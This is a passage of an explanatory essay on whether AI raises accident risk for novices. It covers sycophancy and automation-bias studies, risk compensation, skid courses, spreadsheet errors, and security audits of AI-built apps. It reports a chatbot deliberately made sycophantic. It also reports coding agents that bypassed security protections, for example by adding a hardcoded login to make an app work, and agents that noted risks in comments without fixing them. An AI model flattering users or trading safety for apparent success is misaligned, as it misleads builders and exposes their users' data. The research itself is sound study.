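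Some of the cases the algorithm got wrong were easy for nurses working alone, yet nurses using the algorithm mostly didn't overrule it on those cases. The developers conclude from further analysis that participants were neither making less effort nor consciously leaving the decision to the AI, which suggests automation bias more than complacency. They also report that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from an AI's mistakes, but a dozen qualified nurses are too few to settle that question.

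### A chatbot that agrees

People also use chatbots to check their own ideas. This fails if the chatbot is sycophantic, meaning it agrees with users even when they are wrong. *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect on 24 undergraduates who knew only the basics of machine learning.

Each student tried to improve two machine-learning programs, in each of which the researchers had planted four errors. Before starting on a program, students wrote down what they thought was wrong with it, then had 10 to 15 minutes to work on it with a chatbot. The chatbot had instructions to be sycophantic for one program, while for the other the same model had no such instructions and tended to correct mistaken ideas.

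The researchers measured improvement on a scale from 0%, the original program's performance, to 100%, its performance with all the planted errors fixed. Students averaged 49% with the corrective chatbot and 5% with the sycophantic one, which was statistically indistinguishable from no improvement. Quizzes before and after showed that students' wrong beliefs moved towards the truth with the corrective chatbot but not with the sycophantic one.

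Students brought mistaken ideas to both chatbots about equally often, relied on them to a similar degree, and rated them equally helpful and reliable. Most students (71%) did not notice the sycophancy. One student who had spent several turns on irrelevant code said, "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot".

The experiment exaggerates the everyday risk somewhat, because the researchers made one chatbot sycophantic on purpose and encouraged students to state their theories. It also had no group without AI, so it compares two chatbots rather than measuring accident uplift. But it shows that novices can get an AI's approval for their ideas and be no closer to finding their mistake.

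One student rejected the corrective chatbot's diagnosis, which was right, and later rated the chatbot as less reliable because its answer differed from theirs. People can lose the benefit of AI by rejecting good advice as well as by accepting bad advice, so a measure of how well they check the AI's work has to count both errors.

### Measuring how well people check

Suppose a novice reviews 200 pieces of AI output, of which 20 contain a dangerous error and 180 are sound. The novice flags 12 of the dangerous outputs and 18 of the sound ones. The hit rate is the share of dangerous outputs that the novice flags, here 12 of 20, or 60%. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that the novice flags, here 18 of 180, or 10%.

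The hit rate alone is easy to misread, because someone who flags everything scores 100%. Psychologists combine the two rates in a sensitivity index called d′ ("d-prime"):

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

The function $z$ converts a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50% becomes 0, 60% becomes 0.25 and 10% becomes −1.28. For this novice:

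$$d' = 0.25 - (-1.28) \approx 1.5$$

A d′ of 0 means the person flags dangerous and sound outputs at the same rate, so their flags carry no information. Higher values mean they are better at telling the two apart. Under the standard assumptions, the AUC of 0.62 from the law-school experiment corresponds to a d′ of only about 0.4.

The index separates the ability to tell good output from bad from the willingness to raise an alarm:

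| Person checking | Errors caught, of 20 | False alarms, of 180 | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The novice above | 12 (60%) | 18 (10%) | 1.53 |
| A more suspicious novice | 17 (85%) | 56 (31%) | 1.53 |
| The first novice, reading only half the outputs | 6 (30%) | 9 (5%) | 1.12 |

The suspicious novice catches five more errors but also raises 38 more false alarms, and is no better at telling errors from correct outputs. In the third row, the first novice has become complacent. Their d′ falls even though they judge the outputs they read as well as before. A low d′ can therefore mean either that people can't recognise errors or that they aren't reading the outputs, and the two problems need different remedies. Researchers could distinguish the two by recording which outputs people open and how long they spend on them.

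d′ is also imprecise when there are few planted errors. Someone who catches all six errors would have an infinite score, so researchers usually add 0.5 to the count in each category before calculating d′. Six events per person, as in the flight experiment, are enough to compare groups but not to rank individuals.

False alarms can also do harm, because they may lead a user to pay for an unnecessary expert or replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Medical Economics reports that where AI alone outperformed humans, adding a human to double-check its work significantly lowered performance. But in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students using a language model made more accurate diagnoses than either unaided students or the model alone. So people with limited training can improve on a capable AI's results, at least when they have studied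 the subject.

False alarms also make up a larger share of flags as AI improves. The first novice's 30 flags include 12 real errors, or 40%. If the AI made errors in only 1% of its outputs and the novice kept the same hit and false-alarm rates, only about 6% of the flags would be real. Many people would stop checking, and that might be reasonable.

### How much complacency can matter

If people check less as AI improves, better AI might seem likely to cause more accidents. But the AI's errors also become rarer:

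$$\text{uncaught errors} = \text{error rate} \times (1 - \text{hit rate})$$

Suppose an AI makes a dangerous error in 10% of attempts and its users catch 60% of those errors, so 4% of attempts end with an uncaught error. A better model then cuts the error rate to 1%, but its users grow complacent and catch only 20% of errors. Uncaught errors still fall to 0.8% of attempts. Even if users stopped checking altogether, the figure would rise only to 1%, so in this example complacency could not make an attempt riskier than it was with the earlier model.

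For complacency alone to raise the risk per attempt, the new error rate must be higher than the old rate of uncaught errors, here 4%. A smaller improvement in the AI could meet that condition:

| | Errors by the AI | Share caught | Uncaught errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original AI | 10% | 60% | 4% |
| Much better AI, complacent users | 1% | 20% | 0.8% |
| Much better AI, no checking | 1% | 0% | 1% |
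| Slightly better AI, very complacent users | 5% | 10% | 4.5% |

Complacency matters most when the user is a good checker. An expert who caught 95% of the original AI's errors would miss only 0.5 per 100 attempts. If that expert became as complacent as the users in the second row, they would miss 0.8, even though the AI had improved tenfold. A novice who caught only 20% of the original AI's errors was already missing eight per 100 and has little vigilance to lose. Complacency is therefore a stronger objection to giving AI to skilled professionals than to giving it to novices, whose bigger problem is that they can't recognise many of the errors.

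These calculations compare one AI with another. To compare AI with no AI, researchers would replace the 4% with the share of attempts in which people working without AI make a dangerous error and fail to catch it. For a novice doing something difficult, that share could easily be higher than 4%.

Total harm could still rise for other reasons. If users gave the much better AI harder tasks, on which it made errors 6% of the time, and still caught only 20% of them, uncaught errors would reach 4.8%. If the tasks stayed the same, uncaught errors would fall from 4% to 0.8%, and either the number of attempts or the average harm per uncaught error would have to grow more than fivefold to raise total harm alone. The average harm might rise if better models mostly eliminate obvious, minor mistakes and leave those that people discover only after someone has moved into the house.

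## More people attempting harder things

Attempts could plausibly rise fivefold when a job that used to require years of training requires only a few typed sentences. People may also attempt harder jobs than before, which can cause more accidents even if AI makes each kind of job safer.

### Where the added attempts come from

Some added attempts come from people who would otherwise have left the job undone, and others from people who would have hired a professional. For example, a café owner who could never have written a booking app might now build one in a weekend. AI can also lead people to attempt more of the same assignment, as in Active Site's laboratory trial, where AI users started more of the assigned tasks than the internet group did.

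People who already did the work may also take on riskier versions of it. This effect is easy to miss because the number of people and jobs may stay the same. In the repair example, AI cut the accidents of the 1,000 regular amateurs from 50 a year to 10. If about 570 of them now replace the whole fuse box instead of a socket, with an 8% risk of an accident even with AI, the group is back to 50 accidents a year. This can happen even if AI also made replacing a fuse box five times safer, so that no single job has become more dangerous. An experiment that gives everyone the same task can't detect this effect.

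School driving lessons are a precedent for AI bringing newcomers into an activity. The review *School-based driver education for the prevention of traffic crashes* (Roberts and Kwan, 2001) found that lessons led teenagers to get their licences earlier. In one trial, 27.5% of students with lessons crashed, compared with 26.7% of those without. In another, the figures were 16% and 14.5%. Both differences could be due to chance, but the review suggests that lessons may modestly increase the share of teenagers who crash. Crashes per licensed driver would not have shown any increase that came from having more teenagers on the road. The analogy is limited because most of those teenagers would have learned to drive eventually, whereas many people who build apps with AI would never have learned to program.

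### Risk compensation

People may also take more risks because they feel better protected, which economists call risk compensation. A driver with a seat belt is less likely to be hurt in a crash, and so has less reason to drive carefully. Sam Peltzman made the idea famous with *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), a study of American car-safety rules that found evidence broadly consistent with drivers taking more risks after the rules came in. In an interview with Chris Strong, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he recalls finding that the 1966 rules caused more accidents but made them less harmful, so the number of drivers killed did not change.

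Drivers would have to change their behaviour a great deal to cancel the whole benefit of a seat belt. Laboratory evidence suggests that belts prevent 40% to 50% of front-seat passenger deaths in a given set of crashes. Belted drivers would therefore need to crash roughly 1.7 to 2 times as often for the number of these deaths to stay the same.

Pedestrians and cyclists provide a cleaner test, because a driver's seat belt doesn't protect them. If belts make drivers careless, more pedestrians and cyclists should die. Earlier studies disagreed about whether this happens. Some also had the problem that people are more likely to buckle up when driving is dangerous, which can make belts look harmful. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, dealt with this problem by studying the changes in belt use that state laws caused across the United States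 between 1983 and 1997. Deaths fell among people in cars and did not change significantly among people outside them. They estimated that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year.

Peltzman now calls his seat-belt research "a primitive piece of work" and says he would ask an undergraduate to redo it. He adds that his critics accept the basic theory and disagree about how large the response is in particular cases. That seems right, because its size varies a lot between studies.

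*Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations* (Vertlib, Rosenzweig and colleagues, 2023) compared speeding tickets across 6,318 car models in Israel. Models with warning systems, such as lane-departure alerts, had about 11% to 14% more tickets after adjustment for distance driven and other factors. The link held only for models whose drivers were prone to other violations, judging by their parking tickets. It may also reflect fast drivers choosing better-equipped models.

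Some safety measures seem to lead to little or no extra risk-taking. Some doctors feared that giving people rescue kits of naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses, would encourage riskier drug use. *Opioid overdose prevention and naloxone rescue kits* reports that studies of heroin users found no clear evidence of this, and that overdose deaths fell in communities with kit programmes. A likely reason is that naloxone causes withdrawal, which users badly want to avoid. Asking an AI to repair a mistake is rarely that unpleasant, so this deterrent wouldn't apply to most AI users.

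Risk compensation could occur with AI if users feel it protects them. For example, someone who expects a coding agent to undo any mistake may experiment on a live database instead of a copy. But unlike a seat belt, AI also enables people to do things they couldn't do at all before. Attempts could therefore rise steeply even if users were no more willing to take risks.

### Skid courses in Norway and Finland

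The closest precedent for a tool that makes novices feel more capable may be the skid course, which teaches drivers to regain control on slippery roads. Until the end of the 1980s, every new driver in Norway had to take one. The researcher who evaluated the training was surprised to find that new drivers had more crashes after it, according to the International Road Federation's *Training Drivers To Have The Insight To Avoid Emergency Situations* (2014).

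The detailed results are more mixed. Glad (1988), in *Phase 2 in the Driver Education*, found that a slippery-road course during basic training had no effect on accident risk. A slippery-road course in the second phase raised the risk for a couple of years, but only among men. A second-phase course on driving in the dark lowered men's risk.

Norway also had a slippery-road course for drivers of heavy vehicles, which the International Road Federation counts as another case of training that appeared to increase crashes. Christensen and Glad (1996) studied the course using three methods, all of which pointed to a higher risk afterward, but only one result was statistically significant. They concluded that the course had not reduced accidents and that it was uncertain whether it had increased them.

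The International Road Federation reports that one study in Finland found more crashes after a short compulsory skid course. Another found no change. *Does increased confidence among novice drivers imply decrease safety* is based on questionnaires sent to 41,000 new drivers, about three-quarters of whom replied. Half had got their licences in 1989, just before Finland made skid training compulsory, and half in 1990, just after. The two groups had similar numbers of accidents on slippery roads. A smaller survey found that the drivers with skid training were more confident in their skills and less afraid of slippery roads.

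A meta-analysis cited by the International Road Federation combined six studies of emergency-skills training. Crash rates were 12% higher after courses for car drivers and 45% higher after courses for ambulance drivers. The Dutch road-safety institute SWOV is more guarded about the Nordic courses. Its *How useful is additional training after driving licence acquisition* reasonably concludes that they either had no effect on crash risk or increased it.

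The usual explanation is that drivers rarely need to correct a skid, so they soon forget how, but they stay confident because they remember passing a course. On a snowy night, a driver with skid training may set out when one without it would stay at home. Overconfidence would then lead to more trips on dangerous roads.

A Swedish experiment supports part of this explanation. Gregersen (1996), in *Young drivers' overestimation of their own skill*, randomly assigned 53 learner drivers to one of two half-hour lessons. One aimed to make them as skilled as possible at braking and avoiding obstacles, and the other to show them how limited and unpredictable their skills were. A week later, the drivers from the skill lesson rated themselves higher, but the two groups performed equally well. The experiment did not track later crashes. The Finnish results show that confidence can rise without a measurable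 increase in accidents, and the Finnish researchers argue that what matters is how drivers use their skills.

Overconfidence may not be the only problem with skid courses. Regaining control often requires a counterintuitive movement, and people under pressure fall back on reflexes. A short course can't replace a reflex, so some trained drivers may have reacted wrongly even though they knew what to do.

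Unlike a driving course, AI stays available while people do the task, so they can keep much of the added competence for as long as they have access to it. The equivalent for slippery roads is electronic stability control (ESC), which helps the driver keep control of the car in a skid. According to *Life-saving benefits of ESC continue to accrue* (2016), from the American road-safety institute IIHS, ESC cuts the risk of a fatal single-vehicle crash by about half.

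A chatbot falls between the course and stability control. It is available during the job, but it usually needs the user to describe the problem first, and it can't help much in an emergency that lasts two seconds. An AI agent that can detect and block a dangerous command is closer to stability control.

### The beginner's rise in confidence

People may become overconfident only after some experience with a task. Sanchez and Dunning, in *Overconfidence among beginners* (2018), ran six studies, four of which gave participants an unfamiliar task to learn, such as diagnosing invented "zombie diseases" from symptoms. The participants were not overconfident at the start, but after a few cases they had formed ambitious and faulty theories about how the task worked, and their confidence rose far ahead of their accuracy. Later cases challenged those theories, so confidence levelled off for a while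 as performance slowly improved. Eventually, confidence began to rise again.

The other two studies looked for the same pattern outside the laboratory. Young adults' ratings of their own financial knowledge rose sharply with age, while their actual knowledge grew slowly.

*The psychology of being a beginner*, a review, complicates the Dunning-Kruger pattern by distinguishing complete beginners from people who have gained a little knowledge. If overconfidence peaks after a little experience, an amateur electrician could be in more danger on the fourth repair than on the first. Counting accidents only during people's first session with an AI could miss that peak.

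None of these studies involved AI, which could shorten the rise in confidence or prolong it. A chatbot that points out a faulty theory after the first repair would reveal the error sooner than it was revealed to the participants, who had to discover it through later cases. A chatbot that silently fixes the user's mistakes would remove the evidence against the theory. Hidden hazards would also leave the user without that evidence, because nothing visibly goes wrong.

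### Spreadsheets

Spreadsheets let people who weren't programmers write what are, in effect, programs. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) summarises 14 laboratory studies in which 967 people built spreadsheets alone and got an average of 3.9% of the cells wrong. Large collections of code inspections in industry found errors in 1.9% to 3.7% of lines, so the spreadsheet builders were not much worse than professional programmers. Other research that Panko cites suggests that inexperienced people make at most about twice as many errors as experienced ones.

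Small error rates add up in a large project. If each step has an independent chance $p$ of being wrong, the chance of at least one error in $n$ steps is:

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

Better tools can reduce errors per step, but a bigger project can still raise the overall chance of an error. At an error rate of 3.9% per step, a chain of 25 calculations has a 63% chance of containing an error, and a chain of 100 has a 98% chance. If AI halves the error rate to 1.95%, but the user builds something with 100 steps instead of 25, the chance of at least one error rises from 63% to 86%.

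Real spreadsheets are roughly as bad as this formula predicts. When auditors and other inspectors spent days examining each of 85 spreadsheets in use, they found errors in 94% of them.

Programmers differ from people who build spreadsheets in how much they check their work. Panko (2003), in *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development*, reports that software projects usually devote about a third of their effort to correcting errors after the program is written. Programmers also inspect code in teams, because one inspector typically finds only 20% to 40% of the errors. Spreadsheet builders rarely test their work systematically, and their employers rarely require it.

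Overconfidence may be the reason. In one of Panko's experiments, 35 students each built a small financial spreadsheet alone and then estimated the chance that they had made an error. Their average estimate was 18%, but 86% of them had made one. When one class saw these results, well over half of those who had worked alone still raised their hands to say they were among the few who had made no errors.

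Harder tasks tend to widen this gap, because people's accuracy falls a lot while their confidence falls only slightly. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect. Someone who moves from a personal budget to a company's payroll may therefore feel nearly as sure as before while making many more mistakes. In a second experiment, Panko told some students how many earlier students had gone wrong on the same task, which modestly reduced overconfidence and errors. An app-building platform could similarly tell users how often apps like theirs have serious flaws.

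Spreadsheets are a useful precedent for errors but a poor one for accidents, because a wrong cell may harm nobody and the audits don't measure how much damage the errors did. People who calculated by hand also made mistakes, so the baseline error rate is not zero. AI can also review and test its own work, while a traditional spreadsheet program could not do this for its users' work.

### When wider access was safe

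Skid courses and spreadsheets alone would be a biased set of precedents, because in other cases ordinary people safely took over work that professionals used to do.

People who take blood thinners such as warfarin need regular blood tests, because too little of the drug allows dangerous clots and too much causes bleeding. Doctors used to adjust the dose, but portable testing devices now let some patients do it at home. *Self-monitoring and self-management of oral anticoagulation therapy* (Heneghan, Garcia-Alamino and colleagues, 2016) combined 28 randomised trials with 8,950 participants to compare home testing with ordinary care. Patients who tested themselves and adjusted their own doses had 53% fewer clots and 45% fewer deaths. There was no sign of an increase in major bleeding across all the home-testing trials that reported it (risk ratio 0.95, interval 0.80 to 1.12).

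These patients had several advantages over a typical chatbot user. They had training, a device that gave them a number, and a fixed schedule that matched the number to a dose. Heneghan and colleagues also stress that the method does not suit everyone, whereas AI users mostly decide for themselves whether to use AI.

Public defibrillators have a similar safety record with newcomers. An automated defibrillator analyses the heart's rhythm and allows a shock only if it detects a rhythm that needs one. A large American trial trained more than 19,000 volunteers to respond to cardiac arrests, some with defibrillators and some with only CPR (chest compressions and rescue breaths). *Public-Access Defibrillation and Survival After Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* reports 30 survivors among 128 arrests in the defibrillator group and 15 among 107 in the CPR-only group. The volunteers gave no inappropriate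 shocks. Adverse events were rare in both groups, at 0.3% with defibrillators and 0.2% without, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Public Access Defibrillation Trial* (2010).

A defibrillator does one job and can withhold a shock when it would be inappropriate. It is also used on people who will probably die without help, so there is little risk in an untrained rescuer trying. A general-purpose chatbot helps with thousands of jobs, many of which could safely wait for a professional. But developers could build similar limits into AI tools for particular tasks. For example, an app-building tool could block publication until the app passes a security test.

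### How many people now build software with AI

The clearest figures on new attempts come from vibe coding, which means building software by describing it to an AI in ordinary language, with little or no review of the code. Lovable, one of the main vibe-coding platforms, reported more than eight million users and over 100,000 new applications a day in early 2026 (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026, *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*). At that rate, users would create about 36 million applications a year, or four to five each.

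Many of these applications are probably experiments that nobody else will ever use. Deng and colleagues collected 8,695 web applications built almost entirely with Lovable or Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and found that 984, about 11%, were online. If the same share held for everything made on Lovable, its users would put about four million applications online a year. This is a rough guess, because the sample came from public code repositories and left out very small projects, and some of the Claude Code users may have been experienced programmers.

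Axios reported in *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* that the security company RedAccess found 380,000 publicly accessible apps and other items built with tools from Lovable and three other companies. Some were internal tools that employees without engineering training had made for their companies, often without approval. RedAccess's chief executive, Dor Zvi, said his mother was building with Lovable. Some of the apps exposed private data, but the platforms pointed out that a public app is not in itself a security failure.

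These figures show that people are building a lot, but not how much of that building AI added. Zvi's mother is presumably a newcomer. A tool that an employee makes for the office may have replaced a hired developer's work, a spreadsheet or nothing, and an experienced programmer may be attempting a larger project than before. By the break-even rule, a tenfold increase in the number of novices' live apps would cancel out a tenfold improvement in the apps' safety.

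The same problem affects figures on how many people ask AI about their health, a legal dispute or a faulty socket. Some would have searched the web instead, and others still see a professional. A survey about one recent job could identify people who have moved on to riskier work by asking what they would have done without AI and whether they had tried anything as difficult before.

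## Software built by people who cannot program

The number of apps people build with AI does not show how many of those apps are dangerous. Researchers can check for dangerous flaws more easily in software than in most fields, because anyone with the right skills can inspect a published app, while a badly wired socket is hidden in someone's wall. There is much less data on who built the apps and whether anyone came to harm than on the flaws themselves.

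### Two early experiments

Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave 47 people, mostly students, five short programming tasks, each with a common security mistake that was easy to make. They randomly assigned 33 people to work with an assistant based on Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, and 14 to work without it. Everyone could search the web and had up to two hours.

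| Task | Secure answers with AI | Secure answers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message digitally | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only | 12% | 29% |
| Add an entry to a database | 36% | 50% |
| Format a number, in the language C | 21% | 14% |

AI users did worse on four of the five tasks, yet on every task they rated their answers as more secure than the control group rated theirs. The programmers who trusted the assistant least tended to write the safest code, and 87% of the secure answers in the AI group differed considerably from anything the AI had written. In the law-school experiments, AI users were also more confident, but they were right more often.

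The evidence is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. The control group had only 14 people, so each person accounts for seven percentage points. After adjustment for experience and training, access to AI roughly halved the odds of a secure answer across all tasks, but the p-value was 0.056, just short of statistical significance. No single task showed a significant difference once the researchers corrected for testing five of them. The paper also gives two figures for the share of the control group that left the database open to attack, 7% in the text and 21% in a table. The difference from the AI group would be significant only with the lower figure.

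*Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022) found a much smaller effect. In the study, 58 students had two weeks to write the functions of a shopping-list program in C, and half had an AI assistant that suggested the next few lines as they typed. The AI group produced severe security bugs at a rate no more than 10% above the control group's. Of the AI group's bugs, 63% were in code the students had written themselves and 36% were in suggestions they had accepted. Of the 105 people who signed up, 47 never finished, so the two groups may have differed by the end.

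The two results are compatible. Typical mistakes in C involve memory handling, and Perry and colleagues also found no clear harm from AI on their one C task. Their other tasks depended more on knowing which ready-made tools are safe, and Codex often suggested unsafe ones. Their assistant could also supply a whole answer to paste in, while Sandoval and colleagues gave students short suggestions to fit into their own program.

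Both experiments are now mainly of historical interest. Codex didn't make its users more competent at several of the tasks. For example, 67% of AI users wrote working encryption code, compared with 79% of the control group. Current models are far better at this. The participants could already program, since Perry and colleagues excluded anyone who couldn't read a simple loop. A modern version would need to recruit people who can't program and let them build a whole app.

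### An audit of 200 live apps

Deng and colleagues studied apps that people had already built with newer tools. They searched GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, for traces left by Lovable or Claude Code, and found 74,800 projects. They dropped trivial ones and kept only those in which AI had made the first contribution and at least 90% of later changes and lines of code, which left 9,041 applications. Half had more than about 8,250 lines of code, and the typical project took eight days from first change to last.

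The researchers then randomly chose 200 of the 984 web applications that were online. They examined each one with four combinations of AI models and security instructions, which produced 11,150 reports of possible flaws. After they removed duplicates and tested whether an attacker could exploit each flaw, 1,287 candidates remained. Two of the researchers reviewed these by hand and kept the 1,186 that both considered exploitable.

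Of the 200 apps, 182 (91%) had at least one flaw, and the typical flawed app had six. The researchers rated 18% of the flaws critical and another 47% high in severity. Apps with more than 20,000 lines of code averaged 12.4 flaws, while those with up to 5,000 lines averaged 2.1, although the large apps had fewer flaws per line. Larger spreadsheets also have more errors in total.

The audit method probably did not inflate or deflate these figures much. Outside experts who examined 20 of the projects found nothing that the audit had missed. The method also found 96% of the known flaws in a practice app.

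### A flaw that doesn't show on the screen

The most common flaw was broken access control, which affected 64% of the apps. Access control means checking whether the person asking for information is allowed to have it.

Suppose a dentist builds a booking app. When a patient logs in, the app requests their appointments from the database and displays them. The database should check that the request comes from that patient. If it doesn't, anyone can send the same request with another patient's number, or request everyone's appointments at once. The dentist tests the app by logging in, sees the right appointments and concludes that it works. But every screen would look the same with or without the check. To find out whether it is missing, the dentist would have to do something ordinary patients don't do, such as requesting a stranger's records without logging in.

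One of the audited apps had a related fault in its login page. The code looked up the user's email address and let them in without checking the password, next to a note that the check should be added later. A builder who types the correct password gets in, so they would discover the fault only by trying a wrong one.

Testing whether an app works can make it less safe. In 100 cases, an agent weakened or bypassed a protection while trying to make something work. In one, a login system produced an error, so the agent added a second way to log in with a fixed username and password. This removed the error, so the builder had every reason to think the app had improved.

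### Why the agents made these mistakes

Deng and colleagues sorted the flaws into three classes by reading the code, its history and any comments in it. They attribute 752 of the flaws (63%) to "knowledge defects", where the app needed a protection that the agent didn't supply and the user didn't know to request. Of these, 658 broke a basic rule that nobody had mentioned, such as checking permissions on the server or making text from strangers harmless before displaying it. Someone who can't program has usually never heard of such rules, which professionals learn but rarely write into a request.

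In another 72 cases, the app was safe only if the user completed a step the agent had left to them. One app saved copies of its database as files that the user needed to keep private. The user published them on GitHub with the rest of the project, exposing customers' email addresses and scrambled passwords. An experienced programmer would probably have known to exclude the files.

In 274 flaws (23%), called "objective defects", the agent put a working or presentable app ahead of a safe one, as with the second login route. The other 160 (13%) are "memory defects", in which the agent forgot a security task or completed it in only some places. For example, one agent added a check to a new part of an app but left 11 older entry points open.

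These classes are interpretations, because the researchers didn't watch the apps being built. Still, the classes suggest that in these apps the AI often didn't make up for a novice's missing judgment, even when it could probably have explained the missing rule if asked.

### Safer agents, stronger models and better prompts

To find out what would help, the researchers selected 70 of the flaws and restored each project to its state just before the flaw appeared. They asked a newer agent to build the same feature and checked whether the flaw came back. The standard setup used GPT-5.6 Terra, the middle model of three from OpenAI, and a short request like one a non-expert might write. Seven variations each changed one part of this setup. The researchers ran all eight setups three times per flaw, for 1,680 runs in total.

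| Setup | Runs in which the flaw returned |
|---|---|
| Standard setup | 25.7% |
| Weaker model (Luna) | 39.5% |
| Stronger model (Sol) | 26.2% |
| Agent with added security instructions | 11.9% |
| Request adds that the code should be ready for production | 11.0% |
| Request asks for well-structured code | 22.9% |
| Request asks the agent to review its changes | 23.8% |
| Detailed request with technical instructions | 45.7% |

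Asking for code that was "ready for production" more than halved the rate. This is encouraging because a platform could add the phrase to every request without involving the user. Asking the agent to review its own work hardly helped, even though it sounds like a stronger safeguard.

The stronger model did no better than the middle one, with the flaw returning in 55 runs compared with 54. The two models are neighbours in one family, so this is weak evidence about later models. Moving from the weakest model to the middle one did make a large difference.

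Detailed technical requests led to less secure code, apparently because the agent followed them literally and used less of its own judgment about security. A novice who copies technical instructions from a tutorial may therefore get a less secure app than one who describes the goal in plain words. The researchers deliberately left the relevant security requirement out of every version of the request, so the result doesn't mean that experts write worse requests.

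We can't conclude from the 26% in the standard setup that newer agents avoid three-quarters of all flaws. The researchers picked flaws that an agent had already produced once, and the original agent might not have repeated all of them either. A run also counted as safe if it avoided the old flaw but introduced a different one.

As with spreadsheet errors, even a low rate for each flaw adds up. If the agent had six separate chances to make a dangerous mistake in each app, and made each mistake 11% of the time, about half of the apps would contain at least one flaw. At 25.7%, the share would be 83%.

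In 90 of the 434 runs in which the flaw returned, the agent acknowledged the risk in its record of its work. It often left a warning or a comment in the code instead of fixing the problem. A programmer might read the comment and act on it, but people who build apps without looking at the code won't see it. Deng and colleagues recommend blocking the agent from finishing while a risk is unresolved.

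### What the 91% leaves out

The audit had no comparison group of apps written by people. Human programmers also write insecure software, and Perry and colleagues cite research that found mistakes in the use of encryption tools in 95% of Android apps. That research tested a different kind of app in a different way, but it shows that a high share of flawed apps is not enough to conclude that AI made security worse.

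Deng and colleagues found broken access control in 64% of the applications they audited, compared with 3.7% in the industry figures they print alongside. They warn against comparing the two directly because the methods and the applications differ too much. A search with four AI auditors and two human reviewers will find more flaws than a routine scan.

The audit also did not record how experienced the builders were, and people who publish their code on GitHub may know more than the typical Lovable user. The main results were similar for Lovable and Claude Code projects. If Lovable's users are the less experienced group, this would suggest that experience protects people less than one might hope when the AI writes nearly everything.

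A flaw is also not an accident until it causes harm, and some of the 200 apps may have had no users and no data worth stealing. Harm usually occurs only when someone finds and exploits the flaw. A theft still counts towards accident uplift because the builder did not intend harm, even if the thief did.

### How many apps expose data?

Scans of live apps come closer to measuring harm because they look for private information that strangers can already read. Press accounts of the best-known scan, by RedAccess, differ. Axios reported that about 5,000 of the 380,000 public items contained sensitive corporate data. WIRED, quoted in Slashdot's *Thousands of Vibe-Coded Apps Expose Corporate and Personal Data*, reported that more than 5,000 apps had virtually no security and that close to 2,000 of those seemed to reveal private data.

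If both versions started from the same 380,000 public items, 1.3% of them exposed sensitive data in the first version and 0.5% in the second. The second is probably closer to what RedAccess found, because it distinguishes apps that anyone can open from apps that hold something private.

Even the lower figure is uncertain. PPC Land (2026) reports that WIRED could not be sure the data were real or as sensitive as they looked. Wix, which owns one of the platforms, said that two of the examples appeared to be test sites or to contain AI-generated data. But RedAccess said it had contacted the apparent owners of a few dozen apps, who confirmed that data had been exposed. The researchers found the apps by searching Google and Bing for the platforms' web addresses, so they missed apps that users had moved to their own addresses.

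A newer scan found higher rates. KIberblick's *Lovable-Apps* (2026) reports that the German security company Crissy Field identified 159,041 Lovable projects and examined the 34,545 that used Supabase, a database service. Of these, 24,664 sent database records to visitors who had not logged in. Such records can be harmless, like a shop's product list, but in 7,403 projects they included email addresses. One forum exposed more than 80,000 user profiles.

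| What the scan counted | Apps | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedAccess, as WIRED reported it | about 2,000 | 380,000 public items | 0.5% |
| RedAccess, as Axios reported it | about 5,000 | 380,000 public items | 1.3% |
| Crissy Field, email addresses readable | 7,403 | 159,041 Lovable projects | 4.7% |
| Crissy Field, email addresses readable | 7,403 | 34,545 projects using Supabase | 21% |

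The last two rows describe the same 7,403 projects. The 4.7% is a minimum, because the company didn't examine projects without Supabase, which could also have exposed data. But not every email address on a website is private. *Lovable AI Data Leak* (Ganglani, 2026) puts the number of leaking apps in this scan at about 4,000, which would be 2.5% of all the projects.

Abbi Labs' *Security monitoring for AI-built apps*, a page selling security scans, cites a study by the company UpGuard of about 300,000 websites that use Supabase, whether or not they were built with AI. Strangers could read personal data on 9,104 of them, or 3%, compared with the 21% Crissy Field found among Lovable projects that use Supabase. The two figures are hard to compare directly because UpGuard requested only one table from each database, while Crissy Field looked at whatever records a page sent. UpGuard's sites also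 include an unknown number built with AI. Running the same scan on AI-built and other sites would give a fairer comparison, although the two groups might still differ in size, age and purpose.

### Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents that attracted wide attention in January 2026. Its founder said he hadn't written a single line of its code. The security company Wiz browsed the site like an ordinary visitor and, within minutes, found a key that gave full access to its database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the database held 1.5 million access tokens, which would let a stranger take over any agent's account. It also held tens of thousands of email addresses and 4,060 private conversations, some of which contained keys to users' accounts with other companies.

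Supabase expects apps to show the key publicly, which is safe as long as the database has rules about who may read or change each row. Moltbook's mistake was leaving out those rules. Anyone could also edit posts, and Wiz changed one as a test.

Wiz contacted the site's maintainer at 21:48 on January 31, and the last fix was in place by about 01:00. The first of several repairs stopped strangers from reading the most sensitive tables but not from changing posts. Wiz deleted the data it had accessed and reports no theft. Another researcher had independently found the same hole, so others could have too, but on the available evidence Moltbook appears to have been a near miss.

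The Moltbook exposure is also an imperfect example of a novice's accident. Neowin's *Moltbook had an exposed database with over 20,000 emails* identifies the founder as the chief executive of another technology company, and he said he had a vision for the site's technical architecture. However, Gal Nagli of Wiz told Fortune (2026) that Wiz had found the same flaw in many other vibe-coded applications.

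### Agents that delete data

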